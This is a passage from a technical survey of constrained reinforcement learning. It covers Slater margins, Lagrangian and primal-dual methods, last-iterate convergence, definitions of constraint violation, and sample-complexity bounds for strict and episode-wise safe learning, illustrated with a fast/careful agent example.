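Latham and Moharrami also give a cautious algorithm that raises the floor by the error bound ε before it searches for a policy. If the unmodified policy does not already meet this higher floor, the algorithm looks for one whose estimated score exceeds it. If it finds none, it stops and reports that it could not certify the problem, instead of returning a policy that might violate the original floor. A true margin above 2ε prevents this, because one ε covers the raised floor and the other covers a possible underestimate of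 the policy's score. With a smaller margin, the algorithm may fail to certify a feasible problem because the data are too sparse.

The multiplier bound extends to several floors. If one policy exceeds each floor k by ρ_k, then the sum of the products ρ_kλ_k* is at most the optimal constrained reward minus this policy's reward. A floor with a small margin can thus have a large multiplier even if the other margins are large.

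The certified margin is meaningful only if the designer has fixed the zero point of the scale without relying on comparisons, which reveal only differences between scores, however many are collected. Adding 1 to every response's score leaves all the comparisons unchanged but raises every policy's average by 1 relative to a fixed floor. Latham and Moharrami acknowledge this and mention an alternative, a floor on the improvement over the reference policy, which does not depend on the zero point.

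Their own experiment avoids the question because they chose the floor to leave a margin. Using a public data set with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, they put the floor on helpfulness and set it 70% of the way from the reference policy's estimated score to the highest achievable one. The margin is the remaining 30%, about 0.10 on the estimated scale.

### When the constraint itself varies

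A single margin is not enough if the constraint changes during training. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, study two-level problems in which an outer procedure keeps revising the reward and the constraint, and an inner agent solves the resulting constrained problem each time. Applications include inferring an unknown constraint from an expert's behaviour and fitting a model of safety costs to human preferences while a policy trains against that model.

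Each version of the constraint might have a Slater policy even as the margins shrink towards zero. If the outer procedure can choose any floor b from 6 up to but not including 10, the fast/careful agent always has a positive margin of 10 − b. But these margins have no positive lower bound, and the crude bound on λ* grows without limit as b approaches 10.

Saxena and Aggarwal therefore assume a uniform Slater condition, which requires a single c > 0 such that every version of the constraint has a policy that exceeds the floor by at least c. This policy may differ between versions. With rewards of size at most R, the algorithm can then keep λ between 0 and 4R/((1−γ)c) throughout training. If the outer procedure is not allowed to raise the floor above 9.5, then c = 0.5 and the upper limit on λ is 80.

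This assumption is much stronger than the original, because it restricts constraints that nobody has written down yet. A designer who chooses the range of floors can enforce it. If the outer procedure learns the constraint from data, it may at any point produce a version with almost no margin, unless the designer also limits the learned constraint.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) replaces expected totals with measures that can give bad outcomes more weight. Its method introduces an auxiliary number t and solves a constrained problem for each fixed t. It assumes Slater's condition holds for every t in some interval around the best value. In practice nobody knows where this interval is, so the paper recommends a heuristic search over t from a reasonable first guess.

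## Learning a policy that meets the floor

A learning agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it cannot write down the linear program. It can still run a policy and record the reward and utility it receives. Lagrangian methods need little more than this data, because they reduce the constrained problem to ordinary reinforcement learning plus a rule for adjusting λ.

### Dual descent

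The simplest such method, dual descent, repeats two steps:

1. Find the best policy for the combined reward r + λg, using any algorithm for ordinary decision processes.
2. Run this policy, estimate its V_g, and set λ ← max(0, λ − η(V_g − b)), where η is a step size.

λ falls when the policy exceeds the floor and rises when the policy misses it. This is gradient descent on the dual function D. Each policy contributes a straight line to D with slope V_g(π) − b, so the surplus measured in step 2 is the slope of D at the current λ. Where two lines cross, D has a corner, and the algorithm uses the slope of whichever policy it found.

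The fast/careful agent has such a corner at λ* = 0.6. With a floor of 6, η = 0.02 and ties broken in favour of fast, the method runs as follows.

| Round | λ | Best policy | V_g | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0, 0.12, 0.24, 0.36, 0.48 | always fast | 0 | +0.12 |
| 6 | 0.60 | always fast (tie) | 0 | +0.12 |
| 7 | 0.72 | always careful | 10 | −0.08 |
| 8 | 0.64 | always careful | 10 | −0.08 |
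| 9 | 0.56 | always fast | 0 | +0.12 |
| 10 | 0.68 | always careful | 10 | −0.08 |
| 11 | 0.60 | always fast (tie) | 0 | +0.12 |

Round 12 repeats round 7, and the cycle continues forever. Each cycle has three careful rounds and two fast ones, so its averages are V_g = 6 and V_r = 6.4, exactly the constrained optimum. But the agent never uses the optimal policy, which is careful with probability 0.6. Each round's policy either misses the floor by 6 or earns 2.4 less reward than the optimum. With a smaller step, η = 0.002, λ settles within 0.012 of its optimal value, but the policy still jumps between the two extremes.

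The averages are right because λ, as in the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, tracks the total shortfall multiplied by η. Here λ never exceeds 0.72, so the total shortfall never exceeds 0.72/0.02 = 36, and the average shortfall is at most 36/T.

Dual descent also takes a lot of computation, because each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Primal-dual methods instead improve the current policy once per round.

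### The natural policy gradient primal-dual method

The method that Ding and colleagues analyse in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* stores a number θ(s, a) for each state and action. The policy chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(θ(s, a)), a form known as softmax. Each round makes two updates, both based on the current policy and multiplier:

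θ ← θ + η₁ F(θ)† ∇L(π, λ)

λ ← P[ λ − η₂(V_g(π) − b) ]

In the first line, ∇L is the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to θ. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in θ changes the action probabilities, and F† is a generalised inverse of F. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by F† gives the natural gradient, which measures step size by the change in behaviour. In the second line, P moves λ to the nearest point in the interval [0, 2/((1−γ)ξ)].

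For softmax policies the first update has a much simpler form. The advantage A_r(s, a) is the expected reward gained by taking action a once in state s and then following π, compared with following π throughout. A_g is the same quantity for utility. With A = A_r + λA_g, the update becomes

π_new(a | s) = π(a | s) · exp( η₁A(s, a)/(1−γ) ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities in state s add up to 1. Actions with a positive combined advantage gain probability relative to the rest. The agent can estimate the advantages from its own runs, so it does not need F or the transition probabilities.

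In the fast/careful example, the choice of action does not affect what happens afterwards, so the advantage of careful over fast is (0.4 + λ) − 1 = λ − 0.6. Each round multiplies the odds of careful by exp(10η₁(λ − 0.6)).

Setting the interval for λ requires knowing a Slater margin ξ. "Always careful" has ξ = 4, so the upper limit is 5, well above λ* = 0.6. Underestimating ξ only makes the interval longer than necessary. Overestimating it is worse, because the interval may then exclude λ*, leaving λ too small to make the agent meet the floor.

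### The convergence theorem

Ding and colleagues fix the number of rounds T in advance and set η₁ = 2 log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, and η₂ = 2(1−γ)/√T. Starting from equal probabilities and λ = 0, the policies π₀, …, π_{T−1} then satisfy

(1/T) Σ (V_r* − V_r(πₜ)) ≤ 7 / ((1−γ)²√T),

[ (1/T) Σ (b − V_g(πₜ)) ]₊ ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1−γ)²√T).

The first line bounds the average loss of reward compared with the constrained optimum V_r*, and the second bounds the average shortfall. The proof combines the two updates:

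1. The policy update is a known rule from online learning, called multiplicative weights. Compared with an optimal constrained policy π*, it keeps the average of (V_r* − V_r(πₜ)) + λₜ(V_g(π*) − V_g(πₜ)) below a constant times 1/√T.
2. The multiplier update is gradient descent on a single number. For any fixed λ in the interval, it keeps the average of (λₜ − λ)(V_g(πₜ) − b) below another constant times 1/√T.
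3. Since V_g(π*) ≥ b, adding the two bounds cancels every term in λₜ. What remains is that the average reward gap plus λ times the average shortfall is at most a constant times 1/√T.

Setting λ = 0 gives the first bound. Setting λ to the top of the interval bounds a penalised error, which the lemma from the previous section converts into a bound on the violation. That lemma applies to a single policy, and some policy has exactly these average values because an average of occupancy measures is an occupancy measure.

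The bounds hold even though the problem is not convex in the policy, and they do not grow with the number of states or actions. The same paper's guarantee for a plain gradient, without F†, is much weaker. The errors shrink only as 1/T^{1/4}, the bound grows with the number of states and actions, and the starting policy must already earn at least V_r*.

The constants are large. With γ = 0.9, the first bound is 700/√T, so it takes 49 million rounds to guarantee an average reward within 0.1 of the optimum. With ξ = 0.7, the second bound reaches 0.1 after about 32 million rounds. These figures assume exact values and advantages. When the agent has to estimate them, the number of trial runs grows as 1/ε⁴ for an accuracy of ε, compared with 1/ε² for the number of rounds.

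A designer can remove the remaining average shortfall by training with a slightly higher floor, b + δ. Ding and colleagues prove that a δ proportional to ε is enough, provided ε is below ξ/2, and that the extra loss of reward is also proportional to ε.

### Why the last policy can be bad

The theorem gives no guarantee for any individual policy among the T. The second bound averages over the rounds before cutting off negative values, so a surplus in one round can cancel a shortfall in another.

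A short run of the fast/careful agent shows how extreme individual policies can be. For T = 100 the prescribed η₂ is 0.02, as in the dual descent example, and each round multiplies the odds of careful by 2 to the power 20(λ − 0.6). The agent starts with even odds and λ = 0, and the first update cuts the odds of careful to 1 in 4,096. λ passes 0.6 after six updates, but by then careful is so unlikely that the agent stays almost always fast until λ exceeds 1.3. It is then almost always careful for 24 rounds while λ falls to 0, and the cycle starts again. The cycle takes about 37 rounds, with an average V_g of 6.6 and an average V_r of 6.0, but nearly every policy in it is close to always fast or always careful.

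Starting near the solution does not prevent this. If the policy deviates slightly from p = 0.6, it pushes λ away from 0.6, which pushes the policy further round the cycle. On a suitable scale, the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of about 1 + 24η₁η₂ each round. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the method on a similar problem with one state and two actions, and the policies also oscillated.

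The designer can apply the theorem directly by deploying a mixture of all T policies, because the mixture's expected totals equal the averages in the theorem. Lu and colleagues object that the designer must store every policy from training, and that the policy drawn may violate the constraint badly. In the run above, a machine that draws a policy from an early round takes the fast action at almost every step. Averaging the action probabilities does not solve the problem in general either, as the two-junction example showed.

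### Making the last policy converge

A last-iterate guarantee covers the final policy itself. There are two main ways to get one, regularisation and optimism.

Regularisation smooths the corner in the dual function. With the entropy bonus described earlier, weighted by τ = 0.1, the fast/careful agent's best policy changes smoothly with λ, and dual descent with the same step of 0.02 converges. V_g rises to about 5.9 within eleven rounds, and the remaining gap then roughly halves in each round. With τ = 0.01, the best policy is so sensitive to λ that a step of 0.02 overshoots and the oscillation returns, so the step must be smaller.

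In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding and colleagues regularise both sides and keep a single update of each per round. The policy receives an entropy bonus, and the multiplier shrinks slightly before each step:

λ ← P[ (1 − ητ)λ − η(V_g(π) − b) ].

For the fast/careful agent with η = 0.02 in both updates, small errors double about every 1,400 rounds without regularisation, but halve about every 460 rounds with τ = 0.1.

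The shrinking term introduces a bias, because λ stops changing only when the shortfall equals τλ. With τ = 0.1, the agent settles at V_g ≈ 5.94 instead of 6. Raising the training floor by 0.065 corrects this. A smaller τ reduces the bias but slows convergence. Ding and colleagues' method takes about 1/ε⁶ rounds to bring the last policy within ε of the optimum in both reward and utility.

Optimism leaves the objective unchanged, so there is no bias to correct. The method first predicts the next policy and multiplier from the most recent gradient. It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step, using the gradient at the predicted point. Each update therefore takes into account the predicted change in the other variable, which damps the cycle. For the fast/careful agent with a step of 0.02, small errors halve about every 700 rounds, whereas without the prediction they double about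 every 700 rounds.

Ding and colleagues prove that the optimistic method's error shrinks by a constant factor per round, but they assume that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often and that the process can start in any state. The factor depends on the problem and may be very close to 1. In their experiment, the optimistic method earned the highest reward of the four methods tested, slightly more than the regularised one. Both ended with policies that met the constraint, but the unmodified primal-dual method's last policy violated it. The fourth method, which adds terms from control engineering to the multiplier update, hardly oscillated but earned far less reward.

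Papers in this literature commonly assume that the process can start in any state, which is often false. The delivery robot, for example, always starts in working order. Lu and colleagues remove this assumption. Their basic algorithm is regularised dual descent, with several policy updates for each update of λ. When training ends, it solves the regularised problem once more for the final λ and returns the resulting policy.

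They then show that one policy update per round is enough. If λ moves slowly, the best policy for the new λ is close to the best policy for the old one, so one update can track it. The tracking works best if the agent first finds an accurate policy for the initial λ. With K policy updates per round, the total number of updates then grows as (1/ε)^(2 + 3/2ᴷ), apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1 and 2.75 for K = 2, and approaches 2 as K grows.

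| Method | Policy updates for a last policy within ε | Updates at ε = 0.01, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised primal-dual (Ding and colleagues) | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² |
| Primal-dual with an accurate start (Lu and colleagues) | 1/ε^3.5 | 10⁷ |
| Regularised dual descent (Lu and colleagues) | 1/ε² | 10⁴ |

These rates are upper bounds for exact gradients, so they rank the proofs more reliably than the algorithms.

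### Constrained policy optimisation

A different approach builds the constraint into every update. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from an exact formula for the effect of replacing a policy π by a new policy π′:

V_g(π′) − V_g(π) = E[ A_g(s, a) ] / (1−γ),

where A_g is the advantage under π, and the average is over the states and actions of π′. The agent has no data on which states π′ will visit, so the method substitutes the states that π visits. This is accurate only if the two policies are similar. In floor form, each update therefore solves a local problem:

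maximise the estimated V_r(π′),

subject to the estimated V_g(π′) ≥ b and an average distance from π of at most δ.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policies within distance δ form the trust region.

If the delivery robot with a floor of 4 takes the fast route with probability p, its true utility is V_g = 5/(1 + p). The linear estimate made at p = 0.1 falls to 4 at p = 0.232, where the true utility is still 4.06. If the trust region is wide enough for the full step, the next update moves to p ≈ 0.2497, close to the optimum of 0.25. The robot never violates the floor because the estimate is below the true utility. In other problems the estimate can be too high, and an update can then violate the floor.

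Achiam and colleagues show that if an update solves the local problem, the new policy misses the floor by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest expected utility advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1.3 on a scale of 10, which is loose. They also give a stricter update that always satisfies the constraint in theory, but its steps are too small to be practical. For neural networks, the algorithm solves the local problem only approximately.

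The advantage over primal-dual methods is that the constraint applies to each policy during training, not only to an average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on the local problem.

### Switching between reward and feasibility

Primal methods do without a multiplier. In the algorithm of Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, the agent estimates V_g in each round and takes one of two steps. If V_g is at least b minus a small tolerance, it updates the policy to increase reward, as if there were no constraint. Otherwise it updates the policy to increase utility. With several constraints, it works on any one that it currently violates. (Ding and colleagues print a formula for this method with the two conditions reversed, but their description in words agrees with the original.)

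Suppose the fast/careful agent uses a tolerance of 0.1 and a natural gradient step that changes the log-odds by 0.01 times the advantage. A reward step then lowers V_g by about 0.014 and a utility step raises it by about 0.024, so V_g eventually stays between 5.88 and 5.93. The agent takes 0.6 utility steps for every reward step, and this ratio is the multiplier λ*.

Xu and colleagues argue that switching reacts faster than a multiplier, which needs time to fall after the agent has met the constraint. The 24 careful rounds in the earlier run illustrate this delay. Their method needs neither a feasible starting policy nor an upper limit for λ, but the designer must choose the tolerance.

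They prove that the reward gap and the violation both shrink as 1/√T. With function approximation, where a parametrised formula replaces the table of states, this was faster than the 1/T^{1/4} rate then known for the primal-dual method's violation. Ding and colleagues have since proved a 1/√T rate for their primal-dual method in that setting too, up to the approximation error. The guarantee for switching also applies to a policy drawn at random, but only from the rounds in which the agent estimated that it was within the tolerance. This excludes the policies with the largest estimated violations, but the guarantee still does not cover the last policy.

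### Exploration

An agent that learns from its own experience cannot know the reward or utility of an action it has hardly tried. In *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020) address this with optimism, here meaning a bonus added to the estimated reward and utility of actions with little data, which leads the agent to try them. They assume that known features of states and actions describe the transitions. After T steps in total, the regret and the violation both grow roughly as √T.

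The agent cannot avoid early violations in this setting, because it learns an action's utility only after taking it. The bonus adds to these violations by making untested actions look safer than the data justify, so λ rises more slowly than it would with the true values. The "safe exploration" of the title therefore means that the total violation grows slowly, and the agent may still miss the floor in any given episode.

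Even when the total violation grows slowly, the final policy may still be bad. An agent that violates the floor by 1 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a total violation of only about √K after K episodes, yet it never stops violating the floor. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that rules this out. With high probability, and for every accuracy ε at once, the algorithm makes only a limited number of errors larger than ε, so its policies converge to optimal ones. The limit grows as 1/ε⁷. The algorithm combines exploration bonuses with the regularised method and gradually reduces both the regularisation and the step size, which removes the bias in the long run.

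Tran and colleagues reduce the number of episodes to about 1/ε⁶ for processes with finitely many states. They present this as improving on an earlier 1/ε¹⁴, but the gain over Kitamura and colleagues' result is modest. Their larger advance is extending the guarantee for the last policy to very large state spaces, where it depends on the complexity of the formulas that approximate the values rather than on the number of states. There is still a wide gap between their result and the lower bound of 1/ε². In their simulation, the regularised method again damped oscillations that persisted without regularisation.

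### Learned representations

Most of these results for large state spaces assume that the designer supplies suitable features. Two papers from 2026 let the agent learn them. Both study low-rank processes, in which each transition probability is a product of two short lists of numbers, one for the present state and action and one for the next state:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′).

The agent does not know φ, and errors in its estimate affect both reward and utility. In each round, Zhou and colleagues fit a transition model to the data, add bonuses for uncertainty, and update the policy and λ as in other primal-dual methods. They distinguish the policy the algorithm returns in each round from the one the agent executes, which also takes random actions to gather data.

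If the share of random actions in round k is k^(−p), the total regret and violation of the returned policies grow as K^(1/2 + p) over K rounds. The random actions add a term of order K^(1 − p) to the totals for the executed policies. Exploring at full strength throughout (p = 0) gives √K for the returned policies, but the totals for the executed policies then grow in proportion to K. The two terms balance at p = 1/4, where the executed policies have totals of order K^(3/4). For a robot that can collide with something during training, the totals for the executed policies are the relevant ones. Even these omit the full data-collection runs that bring the agent to the states where it experiments.

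*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* learns features without a full transition model and proves that the totals for the deployed policies are of order K^(3/4). These totals leave out exploratory runs. With episodes of H steps, each round uses 2H + 1 runs and the totals include only one of them, or one in 201 when H = 100.

The paper's experiments replace the feature search in the proof with a simpler neural-network method, which the theorem does not cover. The paper assumes only a finite list of candidate features, and it leaves open whether √K is possible when the features are unknown. Zhou and colleagues achieve √K for returned policies, but they make the stronger assumption of a finite list of complete transition models that includes the true one.

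## What counts as satisfying the constraint

The guarantees in the previous section all use the floor V_g ≥ b, but some apply it to the last policy, some to a mixture of policies and some to a total over all of training. "Zero violation" can therefore mean different things in different papers. Meeting a stricter definition can require hundreds of times more data.

### The meanings and their formulas

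Suppose an algorithm uses the policies π₁, …, π_T in training and then returns a policy π̂. The returned policy may be the last of them, a mixture of them, or something else computed from them. As before, [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|
| The last policy meets the floor | V_g(π_T) ≥ b |
| The mixture of all policies meets the floor | (1/T) Σ V_g(πₜ) ≥ b |
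| Relaxed feasibility | V_g(π̂) ≥ b − ε |
| Strict feasibility | V_g(π̂) ≥ b |
| Weak violation, with cancellation | [ Σ (b − V_g(πₜ)) ]₊ |
| Strong violation, without cancellation | Σ [ b − V_g(πₜ) ]₊ |
| Episode-wise safety | V_g(πₜ) ≥ b for every t |

Relaxed and strict feasibility apply only to the returned policy. Both also require its reward to be within ε of the constrained optimum, since an agent could otherwise meet the floor while ignoring reward. The last three rows concern behaviour during training. The weak violation is zero exactly when the mixture meets the floor, and the strong violation exactly when every policy does.

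These measures can differ widely when the learner oscillates between fast and careful policies. With a floor of 6, dual descent ends in a repeating cycle of three careful policies, which exceed the floor by 4, and two fast ones, which fall 6 short.

| Measure | Result over one cycle |
|---|---|
| Last policy | exceeds the floor by 4 or misses it by 6, depending on when training stops |
| Mixture of the five policies | V_g = 6, exactly at the floor |
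| Average weak violation | 0 |
| Average strong violation | (2 × 6)/5 = 2.4 |
| Episode-wise safety | fails, because 40% of the policies miss the floor |

If we include the fast rounds at the start of training, the weak total after 1,000 rounds is 30 and the strong total is 2,418. The weak total stays bounded, while the strong total grows by 12 every cycle.

In a comparison of algorithms by Kitamura and colleagues (2024), which marks the strong bounds, Triple-Q has zero violation only in the weak sense, while two linear-programming methods have it in the strong sense. For primal-dual methods that learn by exploring, the usual bound on the weak violation over K episodes is of order √K. The comparison's two strong bounds for these methods are of order K^0.93 and K^(6/7). For a million episodes, ignoring constants, the three bounds are 1,000, about 380,000 and about 139,000. The gap comes from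 the methods and their proofs, since a linear-programming method in the same comparison achieves √K in the strong sense.

### Why exact satisfaction needs more data

Vaswani and colleagues work out how much data relaxed and strict feasibility require. Their learner has a simulator and draws the same number of samples, N, for every pair of state and action. It estimates the transition probabilities and runs dual descent on the estimated process. With S states and A actions, the total number of samples, apart from constants and logarithms, is

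relaxed: SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

strict: SA / ((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²),

where ζ is again the largest Slater margin. The relaxed figure equals the known requirement for an ordinary decision process, so adding a constraint costs essentially no extra data if the policy may miss the floor by ε.

The strict figure is higher because the learner must tighten the floor. It cannot measure V_g exactly, so a policy that appears to meet the floor may in fact miss it slightly. The learner therefore trains with a higher floor, b + Δ, where Δ covers the estimation error. The argument then has four steps:

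1. With N samples per pair, the estimates of V_g are off by about 1/√((1−γ)³N). Δ must be at least this large.
2. The true optimal policy may appear to reach only b − Δ, which is 2Δ below the tightened floor. Since the multiplier is the price of raising the floor, the learner loses at most about 2Δλ* of reward.
3. The tightening and the estimation error together use up at most half of the margin ζ, so λ* is at most about 2/((1−γ)ζ).
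4. Keeping the loss below ε therefore requires Δ to be of order ε(1−γ)ζ. Substituting this into step 1 gives N of order 1/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

In the relaxed case, the learner lowers the training floor by 3ε/8 instead. The figure is smaller because the learner's estimates need to be accurate only to order ε. Lowering the floor also creates a margin of order ε, so the formula doesn't depend on ζ.

The strict case requires 1/((1−γ)ζ)² times as many samples as the relaxed case. This ratio depends only on the margin ζ as a share of the full scale, 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. At that γ, a margin of 4 gives a ratio of 1/0.4² = 6.25, and a margin of 0.5 gives 1/0.05² = 400. For a process with 100 states, 5 actions and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 50 million samples in the relaxed case, and in the strict case about 310 million for ζ = 4 and 20 billion for ζ = 0.5.

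The tightening can be very slight. The theorem sets Δ = ε(1−γ)ζ/20 (the proof uses half of that), which is 0.002 for ε = 0.1 and ζ = 4. For the fast/careful agent, raising the floor from 6 to 6.002 lowers the best reward by 0.0012. The main burden is collecting enough data for such a small adjustment to be sufficient.

In the worst case, every algorithm needs these extra samples. Vaswani and colleagues construct SA + 1 processes, each of which differs from a common base process in at most one transition probability. An algorithm that succeeds on all of them must estimate utility to within about ε(1−γ)ζ. A larger error can make the optimal policy look infeasible, and excluding that policy lowers the reward by more than ε. The number of samples needed for this accuracy matches the number given for strict satisfaction.

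However, the worst case is one with a large multiplier. With a margin of 0.5, the fast/careful agent's multiplier is still only 0.6, compared with the maximum of 40 in step 3. A designer who could show in advance that λ* was small could tighten the floor more and use less data.

"Strict" describes only the expected total of the policy the algorithm returns. Here that policy is a mixture of policies, so a machine that draws one of them may follow a policy whose expected total is below the floor.

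Before these bounds, Bai, Bedi and colleagues used tightening in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) to guarantee a returned policy with no violation from about 1/ε² samples. Triple-Q had needed about 1/ε⁵. On the scale used here, the bound from Bai and colleagues has (1−γ)⁶ in the denominator and the later one has (1−γ)⁵, so the later bound is lower by a factor of 10 at γ = 0.9.

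### Episodes, several floors and long-run averages

An agent without a simulator cannot sample states directly, so it has to start each episode from the beginning and reach the states it needs to learn about. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that such an agent can return a suitable policy after about SAH³/ε² episodes of H steps in the relaxed case and about SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) in the strict case. H takes the place of 1/(1−γ), and the extra factor for strict feasibility has the same form.

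Their proof could not use a standard step from unconstrained learning, because that step relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which a constrained optimum can violate. Their algorithm instead re-estimates the transitions only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, and it rounds λ to a grid, which limits how far the estimates and the policies can depend on each other. The relaxed result matches a lower bound for episodic learning. They compare the strict result with the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, which is for discounted processes with a simulator. They measure violation during training in the weak sense, so the strict guarantee applies to the returned policy and not to the episodes that produced it.

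*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) gives bounds for d floors. Its relaxed bound is d times the single-floor bound, and its strict bound is d³ times the single-floor bound, where ζ is now the joint margin. These factors may not be necessary. The paper cites an earlier relaxed bound that grows only as log d, though with S² in place of S. It also cites a strict bound by Bai and colleagues that is proportional to d but has the extra factor of 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, this older strict bound is lower than the 2025 one if there are four or more floors.

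*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) treats long-run averages, where two quantities set the scale in place of a discount factor or horizon. B bounds the expected time until the process reaches states that it will keep revisiting. W (the paper's H) bounds how much total reward or utility, measured relative to the long-run average, can differ between starting states. The learner tightens the floor by εζ/32.

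| Setting | Relaxed | Strict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, simulator | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) | 1/((1−γ)ζ)² |
| Episodes of H steps, no simulator | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) | (H/ζ)² |
| Discounted, simulator, d floors | dSA/((1−γ)³ε²) | d³SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) | (d/((1−γ)ζ))² |
| Long-run average, simulator | SA(B+W)/ε² | SA(B+W)/(ζ²ε²) | 1/ζ² |

An average utility lies between 0 and 1, so a margin of 4 out of 10 corresponds to ζ = 0.4, and the ratio is again 6.25. The average-reward upper bounds assume a condition on how much values vary from step to step. The lower bound for the part with W applies to every algorithm, but the lower bound for the part with B applies only to algorithms that sample every pair equally often. Wei and colleagues also return a mixture.

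### Zero violation throughout training

Strict feasibility permits any amount of unsafe behaviour before training ends. Episode-wise safety does not, and it generally requires the agent to begin with a policy that it already knows to be safe. To see why, let the fast/careful agent act in episodes of ten steps without discounting, so that V_g = 10p and V_r = 10 − 6p as before. The agent has two buttons and does not know which of them is the careful action. If it presses the left one with probability q, its utility is 10q if that button is careful and 10(1−q) if it is not. These two numbers add up to 10, so they cannot both reach 6. Whatever the agent does in its first episode, it violates the floor in one of the two cases. (With a floor of 5 or less, it could toss a fair coin.)

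Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show how a known safe policy solves this problem. It must exceed the floor by some margin ξ. Their algorithm, restated for a floor, works as follows:

1. After each episode, the agent updates its estimates of transitions, rewards and utilities. It then raises the reward estimates and lowers the utility estimates by allowances that shrink as data accumulate.
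2. If the lowered estimate for the safe policy is no more than halfway between the floor and that policy's true utility, the agent runs the safe policy again.
3. Otherwise it considers all policies whose lowered utility estimate meets the floor, and runs the one with the highest raised reward estimate. A linear program finds this policy.

The raised rewards make the agent try unfamiliar actions, and the lowered utilities stop it from trying them too often. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, every policy in training meets the floor.

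Suppose the known safe policy is careful with probability 0.7, so its utility is 7 and ξ = 1, and the lowered estimates may be as much as 0.4 below the truth. The optimal policy has a true utility of 6, so its lowered estimate may be 5.6, in which case the agent excludes it. But a policy that is careful with probability 0.64 has a lowered estimate of at least 6, which meets the floor, so the agent can use it. This policy earns a reward of 6.16, compared with 6.4 for the optimal policy and 5.8 for the safe one. As the allowance shrinks towards 0, the permitted policies approach the optimum while keeping their true utility above the floor.

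Without a margin, this process could not start. A policy that only just met the floor would always have a lowered estimate below it. The size of the margin also matters, because a small ξ leaves little room to move away from the safe policy. The reward bonus must then be larger to make up for the excluded policies, and the bound on regret becomes

(H³/ξ) √(S³AK)

plus a term that hardly grows with K. Comparable methods that allow √K of violation have H² in place of H³/ξ. Average regret falls as 1/√K, so by these bounds episode-wise safety takes (H/ξ)² times as many episodes to reach the same average reward. For H = 10, this is 6.25 with a margin of 4 and 400 with a margin of 0.5, the same factors as for strict feasibility. Here, though, ξ is the margin of the known policy, not the largest margin ζ.

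### Large state spaces

The linear program becomes impractical when there are many states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for processes in which known features describe the transitions. It satisfies the constraint in every episode, and the computation it needs does not depend on the number of states. The best earlier algorithm for this setting allowed total violation to grow as √K over K episodes and needed computation that grew as K^H, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

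The method replaces the linear program with a search over a single weight, λ. For any λ, the agent can compute a softmax policy from the raised reward estimates and λ times the lowered utility estimates. A larger λ generally makes the policy safer. The agent uses bisection to find roughly the smallest λ whose policy meets the floor on the lowered estimates. If even the largest permitted λ fails, the agent runs the safe policy in that episode.

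Running the safe policy too often would lose reward. But each run provides data about the states it visits, which reduces the uncertainty about its utility. Once this uncertainty is small compared with ξ, the search always succeeds and the safe policy is no longer needed. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that, over K episodes of training, the number that use the safe policy grows only as (log K)/ξ². Increasing training from a thousand episodes to a million therefore at most doubles the bound. The regret is of order √K/ξ, with further factors for the horizon and the number of features.

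It is not known whether the factor 1/ξ is necessary. For the simpler problem with one step per episode, the known lower bound is the larger of √(AK) and 1/ξ². A small margin therefore makes some fixed initial loss unavoidable, but it may not have to slow learning permanently.

### Several objectives, and a coin toss

Some agents must balance several rewards, such as speed and energy use, while meeting safety constraints. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove that, again with high probability and given a known safe policy, no policy executed in training violates the constraints. After T episodes, the returned policy is within order 1/√T of the best safe compromise for a given weighting of the rewards. A second version of the algorithm explores safely once and can then compute a safe policy for any weighting without further trials. The algorithm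 averages the occupancy measures of its policies and returns a single policy that matches the average, so the final guarantee does not rely on a mixture of policies.

During training, however, the guarantee does rely on a coin toss. When the agent has a promising policy that it can't yet show to be safe, it tosses a weighted coin at the start of the episode. It runs the safe policy with probability

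ψ = (b − u) / (b + ξ − u),

where u is the lowered utility estimate of the promising policy, and runs the promising policy otherwise. This makes the expected utility at least (1−ψ)u + ψ(b + ξ) = b.

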